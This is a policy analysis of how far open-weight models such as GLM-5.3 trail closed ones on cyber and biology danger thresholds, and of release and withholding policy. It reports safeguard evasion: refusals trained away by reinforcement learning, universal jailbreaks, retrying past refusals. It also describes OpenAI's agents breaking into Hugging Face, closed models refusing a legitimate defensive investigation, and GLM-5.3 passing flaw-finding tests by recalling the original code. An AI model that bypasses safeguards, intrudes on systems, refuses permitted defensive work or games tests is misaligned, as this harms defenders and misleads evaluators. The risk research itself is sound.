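Anthropic reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of tests but never worked on Claude. This claim calls for caution because Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones. The comparison is also uneven, because Claude runs behind filters on Anthropic's servers and a downloaded model has none. The ExploitBench comparison is easier to believe because Z.ai's own score of 54.4 percent is close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though their test setups differed.

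The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios differed, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in skill.

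Irregular also found a problem with a common kind of test, in which the tester plants a flaw in well-known open-source code and asks the model to find it. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed the original code from memory. A model that remembers the original can find a planted flaw by comparison, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Closed models do this too, so it inflates their scores as well and may not change the lag much.

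### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 has the highest score of any open model on this index, matching the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. The table compares this lag with the other estimates.

| Tester and test | Open model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag in months |
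|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| Irregular, attacks in several stages | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Up to 8 |
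| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 |

Irregular did not calculate a lag. The figure in the table assumes that GPT-5.2 did as well as GLM-5.3, because Irregular named GPT-5.2 as the first closed model to show this kind of progress. If a later closed model was the first to reach GLM-5.3's level, the lag is shorter than the table shows.

Much of the disagreement comes from task length. Open models are four to five months behind on self-contained tasks and perhaps seven or eight months behind on attacks with many dependent steps. The shorter lag is a better guide to how much a model could help a skilled attacker with part of a job, and the longer one to when an open model can do the whole job alone.

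Task length does not explain everything. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February 2026, but AISI and CAISI had already matched the weaker GLM-5.2 to closed models from February. Epoch AI's index probably combines a different mix of skills from their tests. AISI also based its lag estimate on the closed model with the most similar results, and such an estimate can shift by months when several models have nearly equal scores.

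GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 18 August, according to SemiAnalysis. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level in June, so GLM-5.3's general lag was two to three months, shorter than Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026. By contrast, DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind in general than on short cyber tasks. CAISI (2026) put its general lag at about eight months, while AISI put its lag on short cyber tasks at five. A model's general lag is therefore a poor guide to its cyber lag, which can be longer or shorter.

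All these figures compare open models with closed models at full strength. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers get versions that block much of this work. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the American models it tried refused to help. The open model may already be the most useful one available to defenders and attackers who lack special access to a closed model.

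### Delays and withheld weights

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Its launch post promised that they would be "publicly available soon in two weeks", as quoted by SemiAnalysis. That sentence gives no reason, and the model card doesn't mention the delay. Axios reported that Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Until the release, only selected security partners could use it to find and exploit flaws, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once it published the weights.

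Z.ai went ahead with the release, and by autumn people were downloading the model about 410,000 times a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting software.

Two weeks is little time to repair software. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but someone has to fix each one and users then have to install the fix. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for flaws in six Firefox releases before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. Defenders gained more from the lag between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, over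 four months before GLM-5.3's weights were due, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

A short delay before a model's weights are released can still be useful if it lets outsiders test the model while its developer can change its plans. Moonshot left 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the planned release of its weights, and AISI and CAISI published their results four days before the planned release. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence. But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after that model's weights were due.

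Later in the year, Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, and DeepSeek promised stricter tests before release. But neither company is known to have withheld a model because it failed a dangerous-capability test. If the proposed export licences come into force, it will be harder to tell whether a Chinese developer has delayed a release for safety or is waiting for a permit.

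## Which state-backed models have reached a danger threshold

GLM-5.3, from the partly city-funded Chinese company Z.ai, has probably reached OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks. No state-backed open model is known to have reached the Critical threshold. Whether any has reached a biological threshold is much less certain. At least three have higher general scores than Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic switched on its stronger biological safeguards, but the available tests don't show whether any of the three could help a novice make a biological weapon.

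### The five cases compared

For each place, the table lists the most capable open model with enough evidence to estimate its lag. South Korea and Japan have separate rows. In the last four columns, "tested" means somebody tested the dangerous skill itself, and "inferred" means the entry is based on comparing the model's general scores with those of closed models near the threshold. The thresholds for experts are OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2.

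| Model and release | Time lag | Score gap (points) | Biology: help for novices | Biology: help for experts | Cyber: High | Cyber: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 2–3 months | About 3 | Inferred: above | Unknown | Tested: probably reached | Tested: below |
| South Korea: Motif 3, July 2026 | About 5 months | 16 | Inferred: above | Inferred: below | Inferred: near the mark | Inferred: below |
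| Gulf: K2 Horizon, September 2026 | At least 6 months | At least 15 | Inferred: above | Inferred: below | Inferred: near the mark | Inferred: below |
| France: Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | 8–22 months | Unknown | Inferred: probably above | Inferred: below | Inferred: probably below | Inferred: below |
| India: Sarvam 105B, March 2026 | At least 17.7 months | About 39 | Inferred: probably below | Inferred: below | Inferred: below | Inferred: below |
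| Japan: LLM-jp's 172-billion model, December 2024 | About 21 months | Unknown | Inferred: below | Inferred: below | Inferred: below | Inferred: below |

All the lags and gaps come from general benchmarks. The gaps are measured in points on different versions of the Artificial Analysis index, so they are not directly comparable. Japan's row describes a two-year-old model, and its lag is based on tests in Japanese.

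The upper end of Mistral Large 4's range comes from its probable lead over gpt-oss-120b. The lower end comes from K2 Horizon, which probably beats Large 4 and was about level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed model had therefore passed Large 4's level by 19 February 2026, more than eight months before Mistral published the weights.

### Why biology and cyber differ

Anthropic activated its biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the frontier was much lower than it is now. Opus 4 has an ECI of 143.4, and nine Chinese open-weight models score higher in the data that Epoch AI published a year later. The earliest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 145.8 and came out in July 2025, nine weeks after Opus 4.

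These scores are uncertain, so a stricter count includes only models whose whole uncertainty interval lies above 143.4. Four models meet this test: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.5, which is from another Chinese company. Kimi K2.6 has the highest score, at 151.6. Kimi K2.5 was released first, in January 2026, eight months after Opus 4.

Opus 4 is a low bar, however, because OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 and OpenAI judged it to be below High in biology. Only three of the nine Chinese models score higher than o3, two of them by less than a point. Claude Opus 4.8 is a higher bar, because Anthropic had positive evidence that it could plausibly help people who have basic training. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8 in June. An update to the index between those dates raised GLM-5.2's score by about two points, so GLM-5.3 is probably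 still ahead of Opus 4.8 in general ability.

On general scores alone, open models had passed the lowest biology mark by May but not the cyber mark, which is GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 155.9. Kimi K2.6 was 4.3 points short of the cyber mark, although the interval around its score extends to 159.3.

Direct tests soon provided clearer evidence. In AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, and GLM-5.3 was considerably stronger than GLM-5.2. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, so matching it doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 meets the definition of High. There is better evidence for one route to High, which is automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for flaws in Firefox at about $1,000 each. The evidence is much weaker for the other route, automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, because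 GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks.

GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's Astra, the only model rated Critical in cyber by its own developer.

### The French and Korean models

Mistral Large 4 probably has an ECI between 141 (gpt-oss-120b's score) and 157 (Gemini 3.1 Pro's score). It is therefore more likely than not above the mark set by Claude Opus 4, which is near the bottom of that range, and probably below the cyber mark, which is near the top.

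Motif 3 and K2 Horizon are both about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, above Opus 4 and o3 and close to GPT-5.3-Codex, though K2 Horizon's training suited the index unusually well. Whether either model is over a biological threshold depends partly on whose threshold is used. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level but still took precautions.

South Korea's place in the table depends on a model that judges eliminated from the Korean competition. The three teams still competing had lower scores in August, between 31 and 37 points. gpt-oss-120b had scored 33 on an earlier and probably easier version of the index, so the three teams' models are probably just above or just below the Opus 4 mark and well short of the cyber mark.

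### OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss

An inference from a general score assumes that a model is about as far behind in biology as it is overall. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on whether that is true. Researchers at OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous somebody could make gpt-oss-120b once its weights were public, so they tried to make it dangerous themselves.

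They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then gave it a web browser and trained it on biology. The training material included public question sets, data made with biosecurity specialists, and laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for the model to find. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

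Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests to compare the result with a version of o3 that does not refuse and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it asks | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
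| ProtocolQA | Short answers about errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers about what went wrong in unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

The Tacit Knowledge test gives the best evidence that a model's lag in biology can be shorter than its general lag. Kimi K2 scored about the same as o3 on the test, although its ECI of 140.6 is nearly seven points lower. OpenAI released o1, the first closed model to pass Kimi K2's ECI, 6.8 months before Kimi K2's release, and o3 only 2.9 months before it. If no closed model before o3 had done as well on the test, Kimi K2's lag in tacit knowledge was less than half its general lag.

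The test may also make models look closer together than they are, because it is multiple-choice and several models score close to expert level. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the best models came within five points of the experts' 80 percent, and gpt-oss-120b, presumably tested before the extra training in biology, scored 1.2 points below o3.

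TroubleshootingBench is harder to pass from memory. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used in the lab that can't be found online, then described what would happen if a particular step went wrong. The Chinese models scored clearly below gpt-oss, which scored below o3. The study therefore shows that open models can be close to the frontier in one part of biology, but not that they matched o3 in biology as a whole.

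The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the Chinese models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune them or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could get out of those models as a result. They did try to estimate what browsing would add to DeepSeek R1. In four further tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

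OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below the High threshold in both biology and cyber. No result of this kind appears in the biology columns for state-backed models.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training on 264 cybersecurity puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Every model, including o3, failed completely on five simulated networks unless it received hints. Most failures had little to do with security and came from the model managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning approaches that were working.

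A year later, further training more than doubled the ExploitBench score of Z.ai's GLM models in two months. Models of 2026 are much better at long tasks with tools, so specialised training may now be more effective. If so, we can no longer assume that a model just below the cyber threshold will stay below it after fine-tuning. This matters most for Motif 3 and K2 Horizon.

### Reasons to doubt the biology entries

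"Above" in the table's first biology column means only that a model has a higher general score than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 only as a precaution.

The best evidence on whether such models help novices is a randomised laboratory trial that Marshall and colleagues describe, which found no significant benefit overall. The investigators were blinded, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The models tested dated from mid-2025, making them roughly the same generation as the first to receive biological safeguards. The result is therefore a reason to think Anthropic and OpenAI set their marks cautiously, and it bears most directly on models near the Opus 4 mark, such as those of the Korean finalists.

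A trial with so few successes can easily miss a real effect. If 5 percent of novices succeeded without help and a model doubled this to 10 percent, a trial with 100 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four.

The laboratory trial is even weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, whose general score matches the best closed models of June 2026. By then Anthropic had positive evidence about Opus 4.8, and Marshall and colleagues report that OpenAI was still treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. A laboratory trial with current models would be far more informative than another comparison of general scores.

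Entries that place a model below a threshold are uncertain too. After testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" (quoted in Zhang). If a developer with full access to its own model has trouble ruling out help for experts, a general score can't rule it out with much confidence. The entries for Motif 3 and K2 Horizon in the experts' column are therefore less certain than those for Sarvam 105B.

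Zhang also argues that testers should specify the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skill, money, organisation and time. This matters in the gpt-oss study because OpenAI's biology threshold is about novices, but the researchers simulated an attacker with a strong machine-learning team. Testing for the stronger attacker is reasonable. Few novices could do the training themselves, but one skilled group could do it once and post the resulting model for them to download.

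### Projected crossing dates

The dates below add a constant lag to the date of the first closed model at each threshold. They are arithmetic and not forecasts.

| Threshold and first closed model | Starting date | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological safeguards, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's High in biology, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
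| OpenAI's High in cyber, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | August 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| OpenAI's Critical in cyber, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

K2 Horizon and Motif 3 were roughly six months behind the frontier, LG's first K-EXAONE about 12 and Sarvam 105B about 18. On these assumptions, even a developer as far behind as Sarvam would have reached the general level of Claude Opus 4 by November 2026. Sarvam published an updated model that month, but no independent score confirms this.

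Using the lag to estimate when open models will catch up has worked at least once. Epoch AI found that the best open models lag the frontier by four months on average, which implies that one of them would match GPT-5.3-Codex in June 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month, and AISI found it about level with GPT-5.3-Codex on short cyber tasks. Epoch AI's separate cyber lag of six to seven months implies that a Chinese open model would reach Astra's level in March or April 2027.

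The biology dates are the least reliable because their starting point is uncertain. If Claude Opus 4.8, available by June 2026, was the first model that could seriously help novices, every biology date moves about a year later, and GLM-5.3 is the only model in the table likely to have crossed the biology threshold.

The lags may not stay constant either. In well under a year, MBZUAI went from at least nine months behind the frontier with K2 Think V2 to about six months behind with K2 Horizon. Training a model specifically in one hazardous field, as South Korea plans to do for cybersecurity, could also make it reach the danger threshold for that field sooner.

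Removing dangerous material from the training data could keep a model below the biology danger threshold for longer, but removing only some of it may have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without that reduction.

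A pause by the leading closed developers would not change these dates because, for every threshold in the table, a closed model has already crossed it or its developer has treated it as crossed. The dates show when a developer would have a model that reaches each threshold, not when it would publish the weights. The developer could withhold them, and China's proposed export licences could stop Chinese companies from publishing them. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework could change the starting dates for High and Critical.

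## Whether state releases add to the spread of dangerous capability

Outside China, state-backed releases have so far added very little to what a malicious user can do, because a better model was usually available to download on the same day. Chinese releases matter more because they determine how capable a model anyone can download. A state whose models trail China's could still add dangerous capability by publishing a model specialised in a hazardous field, or by overtaking the Chinese models if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

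### Why most releases add little

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what is already possible. For one user and one task, the capability behind that risk can be written as

added capability = max(0, N − A),

where N is how well the user can do the task with the new model and A is how well they can do it with the best tool they already have. Both assume that the user has removed the refusals and done any fine-tuning they can afford. If the new model is weaker for that user and task, it adds nothing.

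At release, most national models, including K2 Horizon, K-EXAONE, Sarvam 105B and Mistral Large 4, ranked below Chinese models that anyone could already download. The clearest exception, Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B, led the open models in 2023 but was far below any danger threshold.

Whether a release adds to the spread of dangerous capability depends on what counts as already available. Zhang notes that developers often find it hard to establish a shared baseline. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was slightly weaker at biology than the closed model o3, so it added nothing compared with o3. But OpenAI can monitor people who use o3, so other open models are a fairer baseline. Zhang reports that gpt-oss could add some biological capability compared with those models.

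The capability already available in open models also keeps rising. *Weekly Review 34/2026* (BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, 2026) reports that four of the five strongest open-weight models were Chinese in August 2026. In November, Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the largest open model by parameter count. If it is also stronger than Kimi K3, the next release from a trailing state will add even less to what is already available.

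### Where the argument fails

A model can have a low general score and still be the best available at one dangerous task. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco, an American company, has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. South Korea's planned cybersecurity model could become a state-backed example of a specialised open model for security work. Z.ai more than doubled its score on exploiting browser flaws by training the same base model further, so a Korean consortium might also make large gains, although it would start from a weaker base.

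Better performance in a local language is a weaker exception. In Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents*, the developers say their largest model matches the strongest open models at understanding Arabic, so an Arabic speaker could already get similar help elsewhere. The smaller versions add more, since the 3.7-billion-parameter model beat every competing open model of up to 5 billion on Arabic and agentic tasks. This could make fraud or propaganda in Arabic cheaper to produce. Better Arabic performance matters much less for biological or cyber thresholds, because computer code is the same in every country and an attacker can translate instructions.

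A cheaper model can matter even if it is no more capable. An attacker could buy 38 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro on AISI's simulated company network for the price of one run with GLM-5.2. The extra runs help only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds. Retrying can also get past refusals, as it did for the few that AISI met from V4 Pro.

Hardware adds to the cost of using a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so a small model can add capability for somebody who cannot run a large one. National models have rarely added capability in this way. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is much smaller than K2 Horizon, but it was available first and scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index.

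The fourth exception would arise if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) whether foreigners should be able to download their models. If Chinese companies stopped when the best open model was four months behind the closed frontier, and nobody else published anything better, a developer that stayed six months behind the frontier would match that model two months later. One that stayed 12 months behind would need eight months, and one that stayed 18 months behind would need 14. After that, each new release could raise the level of dangerous capability that anyone can download.

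Those dates are probably too early, because trailing developers learn from Chinese releases and often build on them. But a state release that adds nothing today could add a lot in a year, even if its developer never gets closer to the closed frontier.

### Building on foreign weights

A government can reach the open frontier much faster by adapting somebody else's model. The table gives some documented examples.

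| National model | Country | Public role | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| humain-m3 | Saudi Arabia | Commissioned by a state-owned company | MiniMax-M3 |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Japan | Partly funded by a national AI programme | DeepSeek V3 |
| Abeja's model | Japan | Funded by the same programme | Qwen |
| Sea-Lion | Singapore | National flagship | Qwen |
| PLLuM | Poland | Government-backed project | Mistral or Mixtral |
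| Krikri | Greece | Government-backed project | Llama |

The Japanese and Singaporean entries come from Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, and the European ones from Consensus Drift. Other cases include Kazakhstan's national model, which two Chinese companies built, according to Colville's *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (2026).

The Saudi case shows how much larger a state-backed model can be when it is built on a foreign model instead of trained from scratch. The ALLaM model that Saudi developers trained from scratch and published has 7 billion parameters. In September 2026 Humain (2026) announced humain-m3, which has 428 billion. The Chinese company MiniMax made it for Humain by training MiniMax's own model on more than a trillion additional tokens of Arabic. Humain planned to publish the weights in October, after safety training.

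The base model was already strong. MiniMax measured its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-development test, at 59 percent, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M3*. LG reported almost the same score for its Korean model five months later. In Liu (2026), *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, analyst Chen Jing contrasts the Saudi arrangement with earlier Chinese exports, when companies mostly sold access to finished products.

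Even so, humain-m3 probably adds little danger. MiniMax had published the base model in June, and a malicious user could download that instead. Training on Arabic text does not teach a model much about exploiting software or growing viruses. The safety training Humain promised also makes little difference, because it does not affect copies of the base model.

An adapted model adds dangerous capability only if its developer has trained it in a dangerous skill better than an attacker could with the base model alone. One more national version also adds little to what already exists. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

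Adapting an existing model also does not always bring a country to the open frontier. Rakuten launched its model in March 2026. If Rakuten built it on the original DeepSeek V3, the base was already 15 months old and had a lower general score than Claude Opus 4, which roughly marks the biological threshold.

Adaptation works only while other companies keep publishing strong models. Consensus Drift suggests that the supply may be tightening, since both Meta and Alibaba have become less open, and that more governments may therefore train from scratch. Some already have their own base models, such as K2 Horizon, which all of the UAE's Jais 3 models use. A restriction meant to slow the spread of Chinese models could thus lead more countries to develop and publish their own.

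### A model of who withholding delays

The marginal-risk argument compares a release with what people have now, but attackers and defenders will keep looking for substitutes if a developer withholds its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long each group would take to find one.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train their own AI model, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers do little unless access is easy. Defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software and networks. The developer can keep its AI model closed, give it to selected defenders before releasing it, or publish the weights at once, with or without safeguards.

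Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). On average, an immediate release would add that share of the model's capability for the group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and a period of one year.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after a year | Share that release adds |
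|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | About 0% | About 100% |

Attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at rate λS, and defenders at rate λD. Withholding delays attackers more than defenders only if defenders find substitutes faster (λD > λS). In the table, attackers find them faster (λS > λD), so keeping the model closed gives sophisticated attackers an average head start of four and a half months. Commey also gives an opposite case, where λS is 0.2, λD is 1.5, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders.

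Even when λS > λD, release is not necessarily better, because opportunistic attackers gain almost all of the capability, nobody can recall the weights, and a model may be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent.

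These percentages are not probabilities. When Commey changed the range of assumptions from narrow to wide, the share for keeping the model closed rose from 7.7 to 32.3 percent. According to Commey, nobody has measured six of the quantities the model needs:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute;
- how long defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
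- how long it takes to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection broad access produces, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attack or defence;
- how often the controls on hosted models block legitimate defenders, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive material can stay on the defender's own machines.

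Benchmarks do not provide any of these. For instance, the four-month lag of open models in cyber is the time between two releases, so it does not show how long a criminal group takes to obtain and use either model.

### A trailing state and one at the open frontier

If a state's model trails others, all three groups can already download a better one, so its release adds almost nothing for attackers or defenders. Release still has ordinary benefits, such as private use, local control and competition, and these may well justify publishing the weights.

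At the open frontier, opportunistic attackers have no equally good model to download. Commey considers a case in which a hostile state already has the capability but domestic defenders do not. Publishing with safeguards is then better than keeping the model closed if

b + h − m > ρI,

where b is the yearly gain in other benefits, h is the harm that defenders prevent with the model, m is the added opportunistic misuse and ρI is the one-time loss from irreversible release, converted into a yearly cost. Commey's baseline values are 0.26 for b, 0.21 for m and 0.13 for ρI, in arbitrary units. Release is therefore better if defenders prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year.

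That result depends heavily on the safeguards. The baseline assumes they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. If they deter none of it, m rises to about 0.60 and defenders must prevent about 0.47 units, more than five times the baseline amount. A Chinese company at the open frontier therefore needs much better evidence than a trailing state that release helps defenders, especially if its model rarely refuses harmful requests.

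Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. This fits open models poorly, because when a Chinese company publishes weights, both can download them on the same day. The outcome then depends on who can put the model to use first. In an extension that allows for this, immediate release with safeguards beats early access for defenders only if defenders are faster.

### Preparation time and defensive access

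AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar capability becomes publicly available without the same safeguards. AISI does not oppose open weights, and it uses them in some of its own safety research.

The value of this time depends on how quickly defenders work. Commey gives the chance that a typical defender finishes before attackers find a substitute and before public release:

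μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of the head start in years. With the baseline rates, which give defenders an average of about five months to deploy, a head start of four months succeeds about half the time and one of seven months 63 percent of the time. Two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay before releasing GLM-5.3, gives about 9 percent. A trailing national model does not shorten the head start, because the Chinese models have already ended it.

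Henry Papadatos, head of SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, takes a stricter view. He told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. US government testers had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so whether it refuses probably depends on how a task is worded. Papadatos also argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

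Closed models are not secure either. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers of closed models can fix these weaknesses for every user. Deciding which models SaferAI's rule covers is a harder problem. The rule would clearly apply to GLM-5.3's successors, but nobody has published the tests needed to decide whether it covers K2 Horizon and Motif 3.

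Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His best evidence is that his company used GLM-5.2 to complete its investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Commey reports that the team analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, that closed models had refused requests containing real attack commands, and that running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines kept the evidence in-house. The case shows that an open model can be useful when closed ones refuse, but not how often this happens. Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated.

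On 24 July, Hugging Face and Mistral joined Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others in a public statement that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the signatories also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Both sides of this debate have a commercial interest. Several signatories sell hardware or hosting for open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which were arguing the opposite in Washington, sell closed models.

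The argument that open models help defenders is strongest for the best open models. A hospital or software maintainer that can use GLM-5.2 would gain little from a weaker national model. Defenders can also get access to a model without a public release. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model, whose weights need not be public, on their own machines, or that closed developers set up an emergency mode for identified responders.

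Mistral has also released Shieldstral, a small open-weight program that screens text and images against written rules. It may help an honest company that hosts an open model, but an attacker can leave it out.

### Insurance after the June 2026 directive

Woodward and Rogoyski defend open weights as insurance against losing access to foreign models. Users outside the United States lost such access in June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models for everybody. The US Commerce Department issued the directive on 12 June, reportedly because somebody had found a way round the models' cyber safeguards. On 26 June the department exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees for Mythos. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

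Lawyers described this as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others and Europe, despite decades of alliance with the United States, built its own system, Galileo.

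The directive also weakened AISI's argument about preparation time, because allied defenders lost the closed models they were supposed to prepare with. National programmes such as India's mission and the Korean competition began before the directive, so it did not cause them, but it gives governments a stronger reason to continue them and perhaps to start larger ones.

However, a government can hold weights as insurance without publishing them. Oman's Moein, for example, is a closed model for internal government use. A government can also insure itself with somebody else's model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing lawfully obtained weights locally, keeping enough hardware to run them and regularly practising the switch from a foreign service. They estimate that the hardware would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting a model to national needs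 less than ten million.

China has made a similar calculation. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, open weights let Chinese officials, banks and soldiers run models offline without relying on a foreign provider that could cut them off.

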